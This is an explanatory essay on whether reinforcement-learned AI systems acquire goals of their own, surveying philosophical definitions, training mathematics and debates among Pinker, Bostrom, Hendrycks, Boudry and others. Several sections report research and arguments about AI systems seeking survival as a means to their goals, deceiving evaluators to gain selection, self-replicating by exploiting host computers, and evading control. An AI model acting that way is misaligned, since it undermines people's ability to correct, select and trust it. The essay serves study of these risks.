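# Do Goals Emerge as Reinforcement-Learned Systems Become More Capable?

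## What it means for a trained system to have goals

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does. The system acts and receives a score, called the reward, and the training procedure makes highly scored behavior more likely. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play chess, Go and StarCraft and to control robots. They also use it to turn language models, which start out as predictors of text, into assistants and into agents that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Nobody writes the behavior of these systems line by line, which raises the question of whether they end up with goals of their own, and whether that becomes more likely as they become more capable. Capability here means what a system can do, as measured by its success on tasks.

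Whether goals emerge matters for safety because a system with a goal works around obstacles, and the obstacle may be a person who wants to correct the system or switch it off. The answer depends on what "goal" means. Here, a goal is a state of affairs that a system acts to bring about, adjusting its behavior when obstacles appear. To decide whether a system has a goal in this sense, philosophers and computer scientists look either at its behavior or at its internal workings.

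### Goals read off from behavior

Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) illustrates the behavioral definition with a chess-playing computer. Its opponent can try to predict the next move by tracing electrical states through the circuits, which Dennett calls the physical stance, or by following the program's instructions, which he calls the design stance. By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex to predict in either way. That left the intentional stance, in which the opponent assumes that the computer has certain information and certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defense), then works out the most rational move. For Dennett, whether the machine "really" has desires makes no difference to that calculation. The choice of stance is practical, and the same person may treat the computer as a rational opponent during the game and as a physical device when it breaks.

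On this definition, a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps predict and explain its behavior. Formal measures quantify related ideas such as goal-directedness, the degree to which a system uses its abilities to pursue a goal.

The obvious worry is that goals become too easy to attribute. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and that a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. They support this with a result from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior. A reward function that assigns zero to everything is consistent with any behavior. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from empty ones, and they hold that the choice of principle is arbitrary, so a system has agency only relative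 to an observer's frame of reference.

That conclusion is probably too strong here. A wall across the slope stops the rock, and the rock's behavior doesn't change in a way that gets it past the wall. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett offers a usable filter, which he calls the unity condition. Attributing a goal is justified when the goal unifies behavior that a mechanistic account does not. For example, an animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. A physiological account is unlikely to find anything that those episodes share and other behavior lacks, but the goal of getting food unifies them.

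### Goals stored inside the system

On the internal definition, a system has a goal if something inside it represents a target and steers its actions toward that target. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives a demanding version, in which a system plans toward internally represented goals if it consistently selects behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to some favored set of outcomes. The paper's example is PlaNet, a reinforcement-learning agent with separate learned parts for estimating the current situation, predicting what an action will change, and predicting reward. PlaNet generates many candidate sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and estimates the total reward along the way. If its reward model has learned to recognize particular outcomes in the environment as desirable, those outcomes are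 its goals.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) adds that goals combine with knowledge, a property that experimenters can test. A runner who wants to avoid injury and then learns that stretching helps will start to stretch. Psychologists use this property to tell goals from habits in animals, by changing an outcome that the animal used to seek. For example, experimenters move the water in a maze, and if the rat stops running to the old place with minimal further training, they take it as evidence that the rat represented a goal. A rat that keeps running to the old place is acting out of habit.

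*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to examine a system's internals rather than rely on its behavior alone. A system that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal, and a system with an unwanted goal may behave well for as long as good behavior serves that goal.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) illustrates problems with the internal definition using the example of a mouse that seeks cheese. Two systems can pursue cheese by quite different internal means, so there may be no common signature to search for. A mouse may also represent only "something yellow" and still reliably find cheese, in which case part of the goal lies in the environment. Whichever definition is used, it is hard to say whether the mouse is after cheese,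 this piece of cheese, or relief from hunger. In a small experiment, Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about agents, because a network that sorts points into two groups does not pursue a goal, and most researchers examine a network's activity while it works rather than its raw weights.

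### A thermostat, a chess program and a booking agent

Bennett describes how Dennett's approach lets us explain the behavior of a wall thermostat set to 65 degrees Fahrenheit. On this reading, the thermostat closed the switch because it perceived that the room was too cold, wanted it at 65, and thought that closing the switch would warm it. Anyone who knows how the switch works can predict the same behavior without assuming that the thermostat wants or thinks anything, so the attribution adds nothing under the unity condition. The thermostat does meet part of the internal definition, because the dial's position represents the target temperature and controls the switch, and turning the dial changes the behavior. But the thermostat predicts no outcomes and has no knowledge to combine with the target, so it will run the furnace all night if somebody leaves a window open.

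A conventional chess program satisfies both definitions, within the limits of the board. Its opponents predict it by looking for the best move. It ranks positions with a scoring function written by its programmers, and searches ahead for moves that lead to good ones. If an opponent blocks one line of attack, the program finds another. Training can produce similar mechanisms. Ngo and colleagues cite research on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by reinforcement learning, which found that it had acquired a range of human chess concepts. Some of these, such as king safety, were concepts that the makers of the engine Stockfish had written into their scoring function by hand. Like the conventional program, AlphaZero acts only on the board and does nothing to stop an opponent from unplugging it.

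Suppose a user tells a language-model agent to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday. When the airline's site fails, the agent tries a travel site, and when the cheapest fare sells out, it books the next cheapest. It is natural to predict such an agent's behavior from its goal. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein (2026) make the same observation about coding agents, which break an objective into subgoals, write and test code, and revise the plan when something fails. They still consider it an open question whether language models have goals, mainly because a small change in the wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's behavior, which makes it hard to see its outputs as steps toward a single goal.

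There is less internal evidence for such agents. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square in text grids of up to 15 by 15 cells. Rotating or mirroring the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to its performance, so the model was not relying on how particular layouts looked. The researchers then used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with that map. This shows that the information was present, but showing that it guides the model's moves would take a further experiment in which researchers alter the stored target and observe the behavior.

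One variation of the task resembles the test with the rat. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. It still reached the goal square nearly always, so its behavior combined something like a goal with something like a habit.

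### Given, acquired and persistent goals

The booking agent got its goal from the prompt. A goal given this way normally lasts only until the session ends. An agent that pursues given goals well has shown capability and a readiness to follow instructions, but this is little evidence of whether it has goals of its own.

An acquired goal is one that training has left in the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior, so it is present in every session whatever the prompt says. Following instructions is a plausible example. OpenAI trained its model InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and the model also followed them in French. Ngo and colleagues take this to suggest that it had learned some representation of obedience that holds across languages. If a model has this acquired goal, booking the flight is an instrumental goal, one it pursues because doing so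 helps with another goal. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake.

A system's goal structure consists of which goals are final and which serve others, how the system weighs them, and how long they last. A person's goal structure changes slowly. Someone who puts family before career on Monday usually still does on Tuesday, both at home and at work. It is much less clear whether language models have anything comparable. Goldstein and Levinstein note that pretraining, later training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request all shape an agent's behavior at once, with no clear hierarchy among them. They consider two interpretations of the resulting instability. Each session may create a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem the same model wrote yesterday. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user,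 may lie behind all the different outputs. If each session does create a separate agent, there may be little to find beyond given goals. A standing goal of pleasing users would be both acquired and persistent, and it should show up as consistency across very different prompts.

### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Even a system that has acquired goals may not store them in any one place. Joe Carlsmith's *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* describes two pictures of how a trained network could hold a goal. In the clean picture, the network has a "goal slot" and a separate goal-pursuing engine, made up of knowledge, skills and the ability to reason about means and ends. Training could then change the goal in the slot, and the same engine would pursue the new one. In the messy picture, what looks like the pursuit of a goal comes from a mix of local rules of thumb, impulses and desires,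 with no sharp line between what the system wants, believes and can do.

Carlsmith connects messiness with being "sphex-ish". The word comes from *Sphex*, a genus of digger wasps known for repeating a fixed nesting routine when an experimenter interferes with it. A sphex-ish system seems to pursue a goal until its circumstances change a little. Systems can be more or less sphex-ish, and he suspects that humans fall somewhere in the middle. People can reason through unfamiliar tasks, but they also reach into the cookie jar without deciding to. AlphaStar, a program trained to play StarCraft, adapts to many different situations in ways that reliably lead to winning, but it is brittle in other respects.

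More capable systems are not necessarily cleaner. The need to cope with many different environments favors explicit reasoning about means and ends, while the need to be quick and efficient in a narrow range of environments favors rules of thumb. A bond trader with the right instincts will often beat one who reasons through each trade, though those instincts may fail in another market. Every real system has limited resources and experience, so Carlsmith expects AI systems at and somewhat above the human level to stay messy to some extent. He adds that messy systems can still be dangerous, as humans are. He also says the distinction between clean and messy is not fully clear to him, and it is best taken as a warning against assuming that a capable system must have a separate component that stores its goal.

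### What a reward does to a policy

A policy is the trained rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. In current systems the policy is a neural network. The network produces a number called a logit for each available action, and a standard formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

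1. The system receives an observation, and the policy assigns a probability to each action.
2. The system draws one action at random according to those probabilities.
3. The environment, or a grader (the process, usually automated, that scores outputs), returns a reward.
4. The training procedure changes the weights in proportion to the reward, so that a positive reward makes the drawn action more probable.

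The most basic rule for the last step is the policy-gradient update:

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the weights, α is the step size, R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*. ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights increases the logarithm of that probability fastest.

In a simple example, a system chooses between two actions, A and B, and the logits themselves serve as the weights. Both logits start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. The system draws A and receives a reward of 1, and the step size is 1. With a softmax, the gradient for A's logit is one minus A's probability, or 0.5, and the gradient for B's logit is minus B's probability, or −0.5. The logits become 0.5 and −0.5. The new probability of A is e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), or 1.65 / (1.65 + 0.61), which is 0.73. If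 the system draws A again and gets the same reward, the probability rises to 0.82. If the first reward had been 0, the first update would have left both probabilities at 0.50.

This update does not directly give the system a goal. The formula includes an action, its probability and the reward as a single number, but not what the reward was for. A reward of 1 moves the probability to 0.73 whether the system found cheese or wrote a correct proof. Textbooks use the standard formalism, which, as Abel and Ho explain, represents an agent's goal by its reward function. That is a convention for describing tasks, whereas reward here means a score that changes the system and need not be anything the system wants. If a goal does arise, it arises indirectly. A real network uses the same weights in many situations, so each update also changes what the system does elsewhere. Over many updates, training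 strengthens whatever internal processes tend to produce rewarded actions. Those processes could be a set of habits or a represented goal.

Before this process begins, language models are pretrained to predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein use the opening of *Anna Karenina* as an example. Given the sentence about unhappy families up to "in its own", the model learns to assign a higher probability to "way". The text supplies the right answer, and no reward is involved. But people with goals wrote much of that text, and Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the goals of human writers and use them to imitate those writers. A network may therefore contain representations of many goals before it receives its first reward.

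Reward comes in afterward, when people or other AI models rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Developers also use tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Training treats an answer as a long series of actions, one for each word or piece of a word. On an agent's task, the only reward may come at the end of many steps.

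### Four claims

People who say that trained systems will have goals may mean any of four things, here in order of increasing strength.

1. Training can produce goals that nobody programmed.
2. Training on long, hard tasks tends to produce such goals.
3. Any sufficiently capable system has goals of its own, however it came about. This is the inevitability claim.
4. Those goals will be few, consistent and far-reaching.

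These claims need different evidence. One well-documented case is enough to show that training *can* produce a goal. Showing a tendency requires comparing many systems and kinds of training. Experiments cannot establish the inevitability claim, because it also covers systems that nobody has built, but one highly capable system without goals of its own would refute it. Its defenders could reply that the system was not yet capable enough, so it is worth asking them in advance what level of capability they mean.

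Ngo and colleagues argue both that trained networks can have internally represented goals and that they will tend to develop them. They take no firm position on how far existing networks have such goals, but argue that these goals will become much more common, because planning toward a goal often makes efficient use of limited data and because developers will increasingly choose designs that can support planning. Their argument is about deep learning and what developers are likely to do, so it does not apply to all capable systems regardless of how they were made.

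They also expect goals to be far-reaching, applying to long periods, large scales, many kinds of task or unfamiliar situations. One reason is that a network may represent "follow instructions" more simply than "follow instructions in English". They make a much weaker claim about whether the goals will be few and consistent, since a single policy could learn several goals, some wanted and some not, that interact as conflicting drives do in a person. Carlsmith is even more doubtful. He says that picturing advanced AI as a tidy maximizer of expected utility is one of the most likely ways the whole discussion of AI alignment could be misguided.

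## Designed, evolved and trained systems compared

Some critics of the inevitability claim argue that a system's goals come from the process that produced it and do not depend on its capability. The psychologist Steven Pinker defended this view in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) and in later essays. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued much the same in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). All three were responding to the fear that intelligent machines will try to take over.

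### The argument from origin

Their reasoning has five steps.

1. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. A system's goals must therefore come from whatever produced the system.
3. Natural selection produced humans. Because it is a competitive process, it gave them goals such as surviving and dominating rivals.
4. Engineers design AI systems, which never went through natural selection.
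5. AI systems will therefore have the goals that engineers give them, and will not seek survival or dominance unless somebody builds that in.

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), published by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Pinker argues that a choice can be called intelligent only in relation to a goal. A basketball strategy, for example, is intelligent if the team is trying to win and stupid if it is trying to lose. On Pinker's account, the goal itself is neither intelligent nor unintelligent, and it "must be exogenously built into a system". LeCun and Zador compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal survive but do not create a drive to dominate.

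They also use animals to show that even evolved creatures can be intelligent without seeking dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight because only the strongest mate. Pinker suggests in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018) that a designed system could resemble the shmoos of the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

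The first step is widely accepted, even by people who find advanced AI alarming. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends a version of it, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. An AI could be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Pinker concludes that there is no reason to expect a hunger for power, but Bostrom concludes that there is no reason to expect human decency either.

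If intelligence is skill at reaching goals, then every intelligent system has some goal while it is working, even if that goal is only to book a flight and lasts ten minutes. Pinker, LeCun and Zador deny only that the system has goals of its own apart from the task, especially the goals of a competitive primate.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler reaches a similar conclusion by comparing what evolution and engineering require of the systems they produce. An organism has to stay alive continuously, act in the world for itself and learn from its own experience, or it leaves no descendants. An AI system can start up on request, do one task and stop. It can learn from data that thousands of other systems collected, and engineers can install a new copy by downloading a file. Engineers judge a product by how well it serves its purpose rather than by whether it reproduces,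 so continuous existence and agency in the world are optional for an engineered system.

Drexler argues that although humans have life goals as well as curiosity, imagination and a talent for imitation, a machine would not develop life goals by applying those skills to tasks, however many, as long as each task is bounded. His argument doesn't depend on anyone writing the system by hand, because he accepts that learned systems may stay opaque. It does depend on developers continuing to build systems for bounded tasks. Developers could choose otherwise, and Drexler allows that agents could emerge unintended, since evolution once produced powerful agents from much simpler cognitive systems.

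### What "designed" means for a trained network

The fourth step, that engineers design AI systems, is fully true of a conventional chess engine. Its programmers decide what counts as a good position and write that decision into the program that chooses the moves. In reinforcement learning, developers decide what counts as a good outcome, but they write that decision into a grader outside the network. The training updates determine what the network itself contains.

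Pinker's remarks on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, conflate the criterion used to train a system with any goal the system has. In the debate with Aaronson, he calls the model awesome at its "designed-in goal of extrapolating text". OpenAI's engineers did choose text prediction as the training criterion, but that choice doesn't determine whether the resulting network has text prediction as a goal, some other goal or none.

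The comparison becomes clearer with two more cases, natural selection and animal breeding.

| | Who sets the criterion? | Does anyone foresee the result? | Where is the goal? | What can people inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine with a hand-written objective | Programmers | Yes in kind, though not move by move | In a scoring function in the code | Everything, line by line |
| Natural selection | Nobody | No | In the animal's nervous system, as drives and desires | Behavior, anatomy and genes, with large gaps in how they connect |
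| Animal breeding | The breeder | The chosen trait, but not its side effects | In the animal's nervous system | Mainly appearance and behavior |
| Reinforcement-learned network | Developers, through the grader | High scores, but often not how the network gets them | In the weights, if there is one, and perhaps spread across them | Every number, but the meaning of only some |

A trained network resembles the chess engine in that people choose the criterion, but in most other respects it is closer to a bred animal. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, develops this comparison. Breeders worked for centuries without knowing the molecular basis of inheritance, and their experiments sometimes went wrong, as when a potato variety turned poisonous because a dormant gene had become active again. Plant breeders still bombard genes with radiation and keep the mutants that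 look useful. If AI systems become harder to understand, engineering would in a sense return to the earlier stage of working without knowledge of the underlying mechanism.

Boudry and Friederich find this fairly reassuring, because a breeder who doesn't understand genes still decides which animals reproduce. But breeders can select only for traits they can observe. *Reply to Boudry* (2026), by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, argues that people will inevitably evaluate complex AI systems by their outward behavior, and that such tests are poor at finding rare catastrophic failures. Unlike breeders, though, AI developers can run the same network a million times, record its activity and alter it.

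Even a goal that someone designed may be very limited. Boudry and Friederich describe the chess engine's goal of winning as short-sighted, confined to the board and unreflective. The engine lacks what AI researchers call situational awareness, an understanding of what it is, how it was trained and how it affects the world. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to build systems that have this awareness, because such systems will be more useful. They would call such a system selfish if its own continued existence were among its unconditional goals, regardless of what its designers wanted.

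### Loosemore's objection

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore complains in *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* that people who warn about AI switch between designed and trained systems. They describe an AI that gathers power because power would help it achieve its assigned goal. Loosemore replies that programmers could add a higher-ranking goal that limits how far means such as gathering power may override everything else. He says his opponents then change the scenario to one in which the AI developed through reinforcement learning, so no programmer could have added such a goal.

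Loosemore considers the switch illegitimate because reinforcement learning could never control a whole intelligent system. It works when rewards come quickly and there are few possible actions. A student who goes to college and gets a good job years later did not arrive at that plan by trying college at random and being rewarded for it. Loosemore estimates that reinforcement learning would need a small circuit board to balance a stick, all the computing power in the local cluster of galaxies to cook a meal, and every molecule in the universe to match Winnie the Pooh.

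That forecast has failed. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train general-purpose agents that write software and carry out long tasks, so a scenario that assumes such training describes ordinary practice. Loosemore was closer to right in predicting that any success would rely on extra machinery. These agents did not learn by trying actions at random, since pretraining on text had already given them most of what they needed to make a sensible first attempt. Loosemore concluded that the reinforcement would then hardly matter, but this doesn't follow, because reinforcement may have more effect on a network that already represents many human goals than on a blank one.

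The proposed remedy of limiting a system's power is also hard to implement. A commenter on the essay points out that "power" is an abstraction and that nobody knows how to program a limit on it. For example, it is unclear whether a chess program told to limit its power would have to give up its queen. A trained network also has no line of code that ranks its goals, so developers have nowhere to insert a higher one. They can add a written instruction or train against the unwanted behavior, but in either case they have to check afterward whether it worked.

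### Three grounds for predicting a system's goals

Bostrom connects a system's origin with its goals more generally by listing three grounds on which people might predict what a very intelligent system will want.

Design competence is one basis for predicting a system's goal. If the designers can engineer a system to stably pursue a particular goal, then it will pursue that goal. The chess engine fully meets this condition. Whether designers can do this with a trained network is the question in dispute, and Bostrom warns that the orthogonality thesis does not imply that it is easy to give a system a goal of the designer's choosing. Step 5 of the argument from origin assumes design competence without defending it.

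Another ground is inheritance. Bostrom was thinking of a computer emulation of a particular human brain, which might keep that person's motives, although the copying could corrupt them. A language model isn't an emulation, but it also inherits from people. It learned from the writing of people who want to survive, win arguments and keep their jobs, and it may represent their goals. LeCun and Zador are right that no AI system went through natural selection, but the people who wrote its training data are products of it. A model may therefore speak and act like a creature that fears death without any history that would have given it the fear. This isn't the same as having the goal of survival, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone.

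The remaining ground, convergent instrumental reasons, applies whether a system is designed, evolved or trained. Many different final goals give a system a reason to keep running and acquire resources, so a designed system might seek survival as a means to its goal even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. The argument made by Pinker and by LeCun and Zador addresses survival and dominance as built-in drives, and applies much less to survival as a means.

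### The human precedent

Whether developers who set the criterion also set the goal is partly a factual question, and humans are the most often cited evidence. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the standard account.

Evolution "optimized" humans to leave more offspring, but people act for pleasure, love and curiosity. In the environment where humans evolved, acting on those motives also led to more children. Today the same motives lead people to use contraception, and a taste for sweet food that once helped them find scarce nutrition makes them overweight. The text applies this reasoning to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that only predicts the next word. If training produces a model with its own objective, that objective has to match the training criterion only on the training data.

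Pinker's own description of human motivation fits this account. In his debate with Aaronson, he lists comfort, pleasure, reputation, curiosity, power, status and the well-being of loved ones among the goals that natural selection built into people, but not leaving as many descendants as possible. So even in humans, the case that the argument from origin treats as settled, the resulting minds want things other than what the process selected for.

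Researchers dispute how far this carries over to AI training. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) objects that evolution and AI training work in different ways. A generation of animals goes through billions of steps of learning, then dies, and what its members learned is lost. Differential reproduction slightly changes the balance of traits only after all this. Evolution thus adjusts a learner's starting point but does not supervise the learning itself. Gradient training directly adjusts the network that acts, after every batch of attempts.

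Pope mainly disputes the prediction that AI capabilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human capabilities did once culture began to accumulate. His objection is weaker against the more modest claim that a system's goals can differ from its training criterion. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* also argues that his standard of proof is too strict, because if knowing the particular mechanism behind a precedent were enough to dismiss it, we would have to dismiss almost every argument from precedent.

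The differences in mechanism do affect how strong the precedent is. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes gradient descent as a kind of selection that starts with abundant variation in its random initial weights and strongly favors patterns that reduce error. Unlike evolution, gradient descent has no built-in way to generate new variation on top of what it has already selected. Such frequent, directed correction should leave less room for a goal that lowers reward during training. A human who dislikes children can live a whole lifetime before selection has any effect, whereas a network that keeps losing reward changes during the same training run.

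But a goal that earns just as much reward as the intended one faces no such pressure. If two goals lead to the same actions throughout training, they earn the same rewards, so the rewards don't favor either. The goals lead to different actions only in a new situation, much as human motives led less reliably to reproduction once contraception became available. Developers who notice the difference can then resume training, whereas evolution works far too slowly to help. The human case therefore supports the first of the four claims about trained systems, that training can produce goals nobody programmed. It is poor evidence of how often this happens, because it is a single case from a process that differs from training in several ways.

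### Hendrycks against Boudry and Friederich

The fourth step of the argument from origin also includes the claim that AI systems never went through natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that they soon will. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) rests on two premises: that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. "Selfish" here describes behavior that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, and does not imply selfish intent. For example, a lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, though it knows nothing about genetics.

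Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions can also apply outside biology. AI agents differ from one another, developers base new versions on old ones, and customers adopt some products more than others. If one company tells its agents not to break the law and a competitor tells its agents not to get caught, the competitor's agents have more options, so Hendrycks expects them to do better and other companies to copy them.

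The Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread, shows what this argument needs. The neuroscientist Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in a form that can be written as:

change in average z = Cov(f / f̄, z) + average change in z from parent to offspring

Here z is any trait, f is fitness (the rate at which an individual reproduces) and f̄ is the average fitness. The covariance, Cov, is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to reproduce more.

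Suppose half the agents in a population obey the law and half merely avoid getting caught, and let z be 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. Businesses make an average of 1 exact copy of each agent in the first group and 1.2 of each agent in the second. Average fitness is then 1.1, and the second group's share rises from 0.50 to 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55, after one round and to about 0.86 after ten. If customers prefer agents that obey the law and the two fitness values are swapped, the share falls to about 0.14 after ten rounds. The same equation describes both cases, and the outcome depends on which agents people copy.

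Boudry and Friederich make a similar reply. They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that these conditions are minimal and that selective breeding meets them too. Breeders have produced many meek, obedient dogs, because aggressive dogs often don't get to reproduce. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of natural selection. He establishes it in the minimal sense, but his conclusion about selfishness holds only when selection is blind.

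Boudry and Friederich describe how far AI development is from blind selection using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, which places evolving populations along several dimensions instead of sorting them into Darwinian and non-Darwinian. In typical Darwinian populations, individuals inherit from a few parents, variations are small and nobody directs the process. AI companies, by contrast, borrow ideas freely from one another, redesign systems from scratch and choose what to release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly varied copies of itself in the wild. Boudry and Friederich consider domestication a better model. A population is domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and it goes feral if it escapes that control.

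They point out that domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people breed fighting dogs and an army might select the most lethal AI. They also don't think market competition must erode safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying became safer because passengers, regulators and courts punished accidents. Such punishment requires people to recognize the failure, which is easier with a plane crash than with an AI system that misleads its evaluators.

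Boudry and Friederich consider this last possibility and find it partly circular. An AI that hides its selfishness to survive selection must already be selfish, so selection has not explained where the selfishness came from. Harris's model may avoid this objection. In the model, AI systems design their successors and humans decide how much computing power each line receives. If deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's fitness on top of its real ability, selection favors both ability and deception. This requires only that some designs happen to look better than they are and that people give those designs more resources, so no system has to begin with a selfish motive. The model leaves out communication between AI systems and any adaptation to human behavior, so it gives no estimate of how likely this is. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment.

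*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a different model, in which aligned behavior is useful to humans but reduces an AI system's ability to replicate. Selection can still favor alignment if people direct their help and rewards to the aligned systems. If people often help the wrong systems, or if AI systems can restore themselves well enough without people, selection favors systems with no alignment. In both models, human control over reproduction helps only to the extent that humans can tell which systems should be copied.

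The dispute resumed in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without them. They doubt that breeding AI would go as smoothly as breeding animals. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which makes them better at deceiving people and escaping. Imperfect control also selects for systems that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

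Boudry answered in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything still depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Boudry also argued, in a commentary in the journal that had published *Evolvable AI*, that the paper overstates how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues replied to the commentary in July, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt or by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers. They acknowledged that evolution did not produce this ability, but it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

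Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems competing and reproducing without supervision would probably become selfish and dangerous, and Hendrycks accepts that humans could prevent this competition by coordinating. They disagree about how firmly humans will keep control. For now, Boudry and Friederich describe how AI systems reproduce more accurately, since people still decide which models to train and run. Their confidence that human selection will prevent selfishness is harder to justify, because it depends on developers being able to see what they are selecting.

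### How much origin settles

Humans are intelligent and often want to dominate one another, but the argument from origin shows that this is no reason to expect the same of every intelligent system. The argument also counts against the simplest form of the inevitability claim, that enough intelligence produces goals by itself. Defenders of that claim can still appeal to Bostrom's third ground, but they must argue for it and cannot rely on the human example.

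Human evolution and animal breeding suggest that choosing what to reward is different from choosing what a system pursues, so a trained system may have goals its developers did not intend. Several influences shape modern language models, and their goals can't be inferred from any one of them. Evolved people wrote the training text, engineers chose the architecture, graders supplied the rewards, and customers influenced which versions were kept. Each of these could leave different tendencies in the same network, and finding out which tendencies amount to goals requires studying the network and its behavior.

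## Theoretical arguments that capability requires goals

A system's origin does not determine what it will pursue, so those who claim that goals are inevitable need to show that no system can become good enough at difficult tasks without acquiring them. The main theoretical arguments start from consistent choices, the length of tasks, the usefulness of staying in operation, and knowledge of how the world works.

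### Money pumps and consistent preferences

The coherence argument has three steps.

1. An agent that does not maximize expected utility will sometimes give up something it values and get nothing in return.
2. Highly capable agents will not do that.
3. Highly capable agents will therefore maximize expected utility.

Utility is a number representing how much an agent prefers an outcome, and expected utility is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. Suppose a gamble offers a 30 percent chance of an outcome with utility 10 and a 70 percent chance of one with utility 0. Its expected utility is 3, so an agent that maximizes expected utility will choose it over a guaranteed outcome with utility 2. People who use the coherence argument usually then predict that such agents will pursue goals, gather resources and resist being shut down.

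The mathematics comes from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that an agent's choices fit the pattern of maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023):

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
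- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to a certain Y, and prefers a certain Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

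The link between the axioms and waste comes from money pump arguments, not from the theorem, which does not refer to trades or losses. These arguments are meant to show that an agent whose preferences violate the axioms will pay for something it could have kept for free.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, gives an example of how ordinary tastes could violate Transitivity. A coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar for the sake of health. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

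Suppose the drinker holds A and will pay 1 for any swap to a preferred cup.

1. The drinker pays 1 to swap A for C.
2. The drinker pays 1 to swap C for B.
3. The drinker pays 1 to swap B for A.

After three trades the drinker holds the original cup and has lost 3. Nothing in these preferences prevents another round.

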